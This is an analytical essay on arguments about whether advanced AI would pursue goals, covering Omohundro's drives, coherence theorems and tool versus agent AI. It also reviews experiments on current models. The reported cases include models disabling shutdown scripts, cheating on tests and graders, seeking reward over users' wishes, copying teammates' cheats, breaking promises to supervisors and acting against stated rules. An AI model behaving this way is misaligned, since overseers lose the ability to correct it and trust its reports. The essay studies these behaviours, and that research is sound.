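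Smalley next argued that a machine with tools like enzymes or ribosomes would have to work in water, and so could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He was wrong that enzymes work only in water. In 1984 the chemists Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had reported an enzyme that worked in an almost dry organic liquid at 100°C. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would reproduce the useful effects of a solvent.

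Smalley's best argument was that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. The atoms have to rearrange along a particular path, and an arm that moves in only a few directions can't guide them along it. Drexler answered that engineers would choose reactions that did work, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted ones. He predicted millions of reaction steps a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. Smalley doubted there would ever be more than "a very, very short list" of workable reactions.

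Only experiments can show how long that list is. The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's ideas that held up, but the lack of one doesn't show that his machines would work. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, speeds and error rates such systems might achieve.

Progress since then has been slow. The researchers in Japan took about an hour and a half to place a dozen atoms, which is hundreds of millions of times slower than the rate Drexler predicted. In 2013 chemists in Manchester described an artificial molecular machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, but it takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in a fraction of a second. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide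 tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has yet built the kind of assembler Drexler described.

AI could speed this up. In his letters, Drexler proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, then using the resulting machines to build others with more precise control. AI already helps with the first step by designing proteins. But chemists would still have to find out which reactions work, so Kelly's argument about experiments applies too. To finish in days, a superintelligence would have to predict almost all of the relevant chemistry correctly from existing data.

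### How fast could robots build more robots?

AI could also replace human labor with ordinary robots, which would be slower but need no new chemistry. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), the research organization Forethought describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, with the number of robots doubling about once a year at first. In the third stage, nanotechnology might shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

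The yearly figure depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. If one robot takes 5,000 hours of human-speed work, including its share of the mining, chipmaking and construction behind it, a robot that works as fast as a person for 20 hours a day could do that work in 250 days. A robot that works at a third of human speed would need just over two years, even if it never broke down. Forethought assumes that AI can do all the thinking and robots can do all the physical work. The robots of 2026 are unreliable and far from able to do that.

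At one doubling a year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, it would take about four and a half years. Either would be extraordinarily fast for industrial growth, but people would still have years to notice and respond, though they might welcome the expansion instead if it was making them rich.

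Growth of this kind also requires the robots to do nearly all the work. In 1980 a NASA study considered a factory on the Moon that would copy itself but import a small share of its parts, such as electronics, that would be the hardest to make there. The same problem would arise on Earth. If people still had to do 5% of the work on each robot, a fixed number of workers could support at most 20 times the output they could produce alone. After that, the number of robots would grow by the same amount each year instead of doubling.

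The remaining 5% would probably include some of the most specialized jobs, such as maintaining lithography machines. Until the robots could do those jobs, the people who did them could stop the expansion by refusing to work. But their employers would have a strong incentive to automate those jobs next.

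## Would an advanced AI pursue goals consistently?

An AI that no longer needed people would be dangerous only if it used its independence to pursue a goal. Bostrom's treacherous turn, for example, requires a machine that keeps the same goal for years while hiding it. Several early skeptics doubted that intelligence would bring such persistence. People in this debate often treat three properties as one, although a system can have any of them without the other two.

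A system's behavior is goal-directed if the system steers toward some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. Its choices are coherent if they fit one consistent ranking, so that no series of them leaves it needlessly worse off by its own standards. It maximizes if it scores its options and picks the one with the highest score.

A person or machine can pursue goals, choose consistently, or score options without doing the other two. Someone who pays for a gym membership and then for a daily box of doughnuts is pursuing goals, but inconsistently and probably without scoring anything. A machine that always presses the left-hand button is consistent, but it has no goal and calculates nothing. A route planner scores thousands of routes and selects the best, but it isn't trying to get anyone there. Its answers also don't fit a single ranking if one user wants the fastest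 route and the next wants the cheapest.

The machine in the classic risk argument has all three properties. It is an expected-utility maximizer, which means it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed ranking of outcomes.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers, Omohundro considers a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this step, although people in lecture audiences had stood up and screamed.

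The same reasoning applies to other means to the same end. If someone changed the robot's goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal. Copies of the robot elsewhere would keep playing if one were destroyed. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013) concluded in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would have motives to break into computers and rob banks, since its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming anyone.

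Omohundro did not assume that the first version of such a robot would be this single-minded. In markets and in evolution, competitors exploit one another's inconsistencies, which creates pressure to remove the ones being exploited now. An AI able to redesign itself could look for every inconsistency that an opponent might ever exploit and remove those that were easy to fix. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems of almost any design to end up close to expected-utility maximizers. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that gives itself a desire for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. He also thought people could counter the drives by building in cooperative goals and creating laws for autonomous systems.

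How strongly a system is driven to protect itself depends on its goal. Suppose a game-playing robot expects to win 10,000 games over the next ten years, and someone has a 1% chance of unplugging it tomorrow. That risk lowers its expected wins by 100, so it gains by spending 50 games' worth of time on a defense that works. A robot that only wants to win its current game has almost nothing to gain from a defense, because nobody is likely to unplug it in the next hour and it might lose on time while building one. Omohundro's argument is therefore much stronger for lasting, open-ended goals than for short tasks.

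### Intelligence, understanding and ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the urge to dominate came from natural selection in one species of primate. He also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and cars, and to have plenty of time to test them.

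Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, so the disagreement is about what follows once a machine has a goal. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) excerpts the collection that included Pinker's essay. In that collection, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that threatening a machine with execution would have no effect unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro, who also contributed, wrote that most systems would meet their goals better by preventing people from turning them off.

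The computer scientist Stuart Russell sided with Omohundro. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him explaining that a capable system would protect itself and acquire resources to succeed at its task, not for their own sake. Russell added that when an objective includes only some of the things that matter, optimizing it often pushes the rest to extremes. A car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore its passengers' comfort and other people's safety wherever doing so saved time.

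Russell later answered both of Pinker's points in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that machines would acquire the worrying desires as subgoals of whatever objective people gave them, and that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Pinker was right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect ambition, but a machine with a big enough job could act ambitiously without any of the primate instincts he described.

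The AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked a different part of the picture, the superintelligence that takes its instructions too literally. In one common story, an AI told to make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip while they beg it to stop. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that this story contradicts itself:

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its calculations short.
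2. If its programmers protest that a plan is the result of such an error, it has strong evidence that they are right.
3. It could go ahead only by treating its own conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows.

Loosemore thought a machine that tolerated such a contradiction would not be intelligent enough to threaten anyone. He attributed the story to an old idea of AI as a set of explicit logical statements, one of which contains the goal. He preferred systems in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints, so that no single badly written statement can determine what the system does. He cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this design, and said there were none of the logical kind.

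Today's large neural networks are much closer to the design Loosemore preferred, and they understand ordinary requests well. But his opponents had already answered that a machine could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still not care. Their protests would show that it had made a mistake only if its goal was to do what they intended. A machine whose goal was to raise dopamine levels would just learn their opinions. Similarly, people know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, but they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood anything.

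Loosemore's argument therefore works for a machine whose goals already refer to human intentions. Modern training may make such goals easier to produce than his opponents expected, since companies can have a model judge its own answers against written principles. This gets the model to act on some of what it understands, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the principles when nobody is checking.

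Goertzel's 2010 essay casts doubt on the idea of a machine that holds one goal forever, though little of it is about coherence itself. Goertzel suspected that anyone building a highly intelligent machine with a realistic amount of computing power would have to accept some fundamental unpredictability, so nobody could prove in advance that the machine would stay close to its original goal. He had sketched a design that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

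Goertzel also doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Supporters of the Singularity Institute answered that they worried mainly about programmers failing to put roughly human values into a machine in the first place, rather than about those values drifting later. Unpredictability makes Omohundro's relentless chess robot less likely, but a powerful machine whose goals might change unpredictably would still be worrying.

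Goertzel proposed instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics, and use that evidence to decide what to do next. AI companies have since done something similar with successive language models. How much they can learn this way depends on whether a more capable system would behave as its predecessors did, and the treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that it would.

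### Money pumps

Omohundro's expectation that AIs would become maximizers relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles, and it has four conditions:

1. **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
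3. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that meets all four acts as if it gave each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest value of

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …,

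where each *p* is the probability of the corresponding outcome.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone meets the conditions, and people often don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pattern violates independence and no assignment of utilities can explain it.

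Coherence arguments try to show that an advanced AI would pursue goals consistently. They hold that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximizer or else accept avoidable losses. In the usual illustration, called a money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay at least a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A and pays a trader a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and is three dollars poorer. If its preferences never change, the trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out.

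An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even if no trader exploits it. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis keeps driving in circles, wasting time and energy.

A money pump only works on an agent that doesn't foresee all three swaps, because an agent that did could refuse the first, even if its preferences were still circular. The money pump also requires someone to offer the right trades, and an AI might work for years without encountering them. But companies run many copies of the same model, so a trader who found circular preferences in one copy could exploit the others too.

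### Do coherence arguments lead to goals?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in a 2018 essay, "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", arguing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a function could assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of everything a system does from start to finish, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that only twitches, which is perfectly coherent even though nobody would worry about it taking over the world.

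The same reasoning applies to the victim of the money pump. If it values trading in circles above all else, it got what it wanted for its three dollars. An observer can call the dollars a loss only by assuming that the agent cares about money and what it ends up holding, and not about the trades themselves. The coherence argument therefore has to assume that the agent cares about outcomes, which is a large part of what Omohundro's critics disputed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence rules out no behavior and so doesn't logically require goals.

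But coherence could still matter for a system that already has some goals. In a reply to Shah, AI Impacts argued that coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't prove that such behavior must occur. An AI that cared about both money and free time, but kept trading them at inconsistent rates, could get more of both by becoming consistent. If it could modify itself, it would have a reason to make that change, whereas the twitching creature would not. How far this force would push a real system depends on how much the system already cares about outcomes and how much it loses by being inconsistent.

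*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity might provide that connection. The utility function that fits the twitching creature is a list of its twitches, so it predicts nothing. "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that predicts millions of moves in games nobody has played yet. If a simple utility function predicts what a system will do in new situations, people have good reason to treat the system as having a goal. But the theorem doesn't establish whether an advanced AI will be like this, because that depends on how people build and train it.

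In a 2023 essay, "There are no coherence theorems", the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim about avoidable losses itself. He questioned completeness, the assumption that an agent presented with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome. It prefers Paris with a $1,000 bonus to Paris without one, but the bonus isn't enough to settle Paris against Rome, so this isn't ordinary indifference. The agent starts with the Paris job and the bonus, swaps that for Rome, and then swaps Rome for Paris without the bonus. It doesn't consider either job it accepts worse than the one it gives up, yet it ends up with the job it started with and $1,000 less.

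Thornley pointed out that an agent can prevent this by following a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent may still move to Rome, but because it gave up Paris with the bonus, it refuses Paris without the bonus. It never ends up with something worse than it could have had, and its preferences remain incomplete, so it isn't an expected-utility maximizer.

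One reply is that the rule makes choices depend on the past. Two agents in Rome with the same preferences and the same offer might have to answer differently because only one of them once had the bonus. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), assumes that what is rational now can't depend on options that are no longer available. That is a substantial assumption about rationality, and violating it would not in itself lose an AI any money, though the AI would need to remember its past options.

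John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a better reply in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first gives one member 10 points and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses either offer and gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 4.5 points. Similarly, the agent can expect to do better by both of its standards if it fills the gap in its preferences in advance.

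This gives an agent a reason to become more like a maximizer, but only where it expects such offers and can bind itself, so it doesn't show that every gap would close. Thornley wants to use the gaps for safety, by training AIs to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they wouldn't give anything up to change the date. Whether such a gap would survive in an AI that can modify itself is still an open problem.

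### The tool AI forecast

If mathematics doesn't force an AI to have goals, people might still give it some because that makes it useful. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that they wouldn't have to. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, took Google Maps as the model for advanced AI. It scores possible routes and displays the best, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky described two kinds of program that share a first step:

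| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Calculate which action would score highest, given existing data | Calculate which action would score highest, given existing data |
| Second step | Explain the result to the user | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the steps, they can always choose the tool's version of the second step. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI this way by default, because practically all software could run like this. He complained that Omohundro had assumed the opposite by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. He also noted, before Shah did, that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to any set of actions, even though it has no overall aim.

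Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), arguing that explaining the result is harder than it sounds. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't check by themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. If programmers instead have the AI choose the explanation that best achieves some effect on the user, its choice of words becomes a way of acting on the world. One reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells the patient that they will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

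Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person can read a message. People notice the software that shows them suggestions because the rest runs out of sight.

Gwern developed this economic point in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", which gave two reasons why people would turn tools into agents. First, waiting for a person is slow and expensive. If a job has 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, the approvals take almost seven hours. A company that removes most of them can undercut one that keeps them. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to think about next, and it can learn from the results. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data and relies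 on people to supply more.

Both reasons have held up well. For a time, the best-known language models were mostly tools that answered questions in a chat window. The leading models of 2026 work as agents. Developers trained them by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, which taught them to choose their own intermediate steps. Developers also gave them access to browsers, files and other software.

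Companies sell agents to consumers too. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers. It can browse websites, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets for the user.

Tool AI was therefore wrong as a forecast of what people would build, but Karnofsky was right about the engineering. The same model can suggest an email or send it, and the difference is a fairly small amount of software, so developers can keep tool mode or abandon it with equal ease. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and thought this would take a programmer who ignored conventional wisdom about safety. Companies instead built agents to sell help with everyday work and errands. Tool AI survives as a safety measure, since users can still require approval for purchases or other risky steps.

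The spread of AI agents shows that they are useful, but not whether they are maximizers. An agent that books the cheapest flight is goal-directed while it searches, and will try another website if the first one fails. It may then start a task with a completely different aim for someone else. It could also choose a different hotel when the user describes the same two options in reverse order. A customer might never notice this inconsistency, because the agent only has to be consistent enough to finish the job. Companies are selling competence at tasks, which many mixtures of habits, imitation and planning could provide.

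Experiments on models' consistency and reward-seeking test this more directly than sales do. But part of Omohundro's argument may apply even to an agent without one fixed ranking of outcomes. If an agent has a month to complete a project and someone plans to close its account after a week, it could work out that keeping the account open would help it finish, even if its other preferences are muddled.

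## What current models show about goals and consistency

Researchers can't yet read a model's goals off its network, so they mostly look for the effects that goals would have on its behavior. If a model had the kind of lasting goal that the classic risk argument assumes, one would expect four things:

1. Its preferences stay the same when someone rewords the question.
2. When something blocks it, it finds another way to the same result.
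3. It pursues the same aim in different settings.
4. Its errors are systematic, so that they keep leading to the same wrong outcome instead of scattering at random.

None of this evidence is conclusive. A model might give stable answers because it learned them from text, and a chess program keeps looking for ways to win but has no aim beyond the game. A model hiding its goal, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, might also appear to have none.

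### Are models' errors systematic or random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0% if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time.

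Suppose an agent writes code that has to pass ten automatic tests. If it passes a given test in a share *p* of its attempts, then for that test the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over the ten tests gives these figures for three agents:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same five tests and fails the other five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
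| Passes each test in half of its attempts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test in 90% of its attempts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first fails predictably. The third is by far the best programmer and also has the highest error-incoherence. A high figure therefore means that an agent would probably avoid most of its remaining failures on another try, not that it is erratic overall.

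Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more random the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained why longer attempts were more incoherent. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. When the researchers let the models reason more, most models became slightly less incoherent. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign of incoherence more than a cause of it.

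Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent than smaller ones, and possibly less, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

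These results give some support to Goertzel, who doubted that a highly intelligent machine would stay predictably close to one goal. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But their experiments mostly used tasks where training had rewarded roughly what the developers wanted. If a company rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn it more accurately.

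Suppose a model's total error is 10, of which 6 comes from randomness, 3 from failing to learn what training rewarded, and 1 from training that rewarded the wrong thing. A more capable model might cut the first two to 0.6 and 0.3 but leave the last at 1. Total error would fall to 1.9, but more than half of it would come from training that rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledged that such errors could come to dominate.

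Random errors are also easier to correct. If an agent chooses the right one of two options 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority vote among five attempts is right about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged. Voting also can't reverse an action that has already done permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

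### Do models have stable preferences?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt at a safety question about being disconnected. A machine with a strong drive to stay switched on would probably answer more consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more consistency in *Utility Engineering*, where they made models choose between two options.

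They wrote 500 possible outcomes, ranging from the model receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. If the variation follows a bell curve, the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

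Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted the utilities to match some of a model's choices and then checked how well they predicted the rest. Random or circular preferences would make such predictions poor.

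The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Random choices would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximizer would. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

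Some of the preferences resemble Omohundro's drives. The larger the model, the more it tended to disfavor futures in which its own preferences had changed a lot. But larger models also disfavored gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues noted that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

Other researchers have found that models' opinions depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models a popular political questionnaire. The answers changed depending on whether and how the researchers forced a choice between the options, and changed again when the models could write freely. In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found similar instability in surveys of models' cultural values.

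Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same way across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. But every version forced the model to choose between two options. A model's preferences could be stable in that format and still change when it writes an essay or carries out a task.

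The order of the options sometimes affected a model's choice. GPT-4o chose option A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and chose A again when the two were swapped. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in either order, and when the amount was $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as expressing indifference. As evidence, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much more accurate.

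Averaging would also help if the model tended to pick the first option when its preferences were weak. The pattern fits the preference gaps Thornley described, where an agent can't rank two options and adding a small bonus to one doesn't change that. Someone exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, by contrast, would take $3,100 over the car. Offering amounts as far apart as $1,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish that person from someone with a gap.

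*Utility Engineering* is still good evidence against the view that models only repeat scattered opinions, but it is much weaker evidence that they have goals. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny this preference if asked directly. The study didn't test whether the implied preference or the stated one, if either, would guide the model's actions in a long task.

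### Does training teach models to seek reward?

A model could also acquire an aim from its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave the same.

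In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies then used the marks they believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader and not the users. The researchers used documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

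They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the models' behavior changed much less over the run.

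In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers again trained two copies, this time on documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty mattered more than finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
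|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it learned from any documents. That version seems to have broken its promise by default and kept it mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

This weakens Brooks's doubt about where a machine's goals would come from. Ordinary training for ability pushed o3 toward following its grader over its developers, though nobody intended that. The tendency apparently came from the training and not from intelligence itself, which fits Pinker's point that being smart is not the same as wanting something. But companies use this kind of training to make their models more capable, so in practice the tendency has appeared along with greater capability.

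The evidence comes mainly from short programming tasks and one training run, and the increase was clearer on some tests than others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the effect may require more of this training or may be specific to o3.

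Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. It predicts that, with total computing fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a model's 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in up to 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts either way. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if the AI rarely reasoned about reward at first, as long as the training was varied enough. If this holds for real models, training an AI on enough variety to be useful for many jobs also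 makes it more likely to pursue the same aim in all of them.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Omohundro's chess robot prevents people from unplugging it so that it can keep playing. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested for similar behavior in "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs". They gave models a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on with the problems.

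In the group's early trials, o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't instructed to allow a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. In later trials with other models and wordings, the rate was as high as 97% even with such an instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models had resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. Palisade's researchers had told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions too, and reported that a few models, including o3 and Grok 4, still sometimes resisted.

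Confusion probably explains most of the resistance to shutdown. If one clear sentence stops a model from protecting itself, the model is unlikely to have a strong, lasting goal of survival. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such a goal, and models that disabled the shutdown program to finish some math problems behaved much as his chess robot would. The results suggest that current models can resist shutdown for the length of a task, and that developers can usually prevent this by stating their priorities.

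Clear instructions also reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. With the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being warned.

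### How much does behavior differ between models and settings?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security start-up, puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. These are some of the rates from December 2026:

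| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Three models from one company have rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%, so neither a general law about intelligent machines nor the company's identity can explain the differences. Developers' training choices probably matter a great deal, as Pinker would have expected of engineers who build in safeguards. But a low rate is hard to interpret because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model could do well on safety tests by recognizing what they reward. A rate of 0.8% could therefore come from a model that avoids cheating or from one that is good at noticing tests.

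The same model can also behave very differently depending on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Agents then worked on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

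An agent that consistently sought reward might copy a teammate's successful cheat, because the success is evidence of what the grader accepts. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which is a poor way to earn reward, so imitation explains that copying better than any consistent goal does.

Models' words and actions don't always match. Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which the rules prohibited certain actions, and used an AI monitor to find violations. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the violation rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

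### Harm without a lasting goal

Current models seem poorly suited to a treacherous turn, because a teammate's example or one added sentence can change their behavior. The early doubts about coherence have therefore held up fairly well for these models, though less well as a reason to expect no harm.

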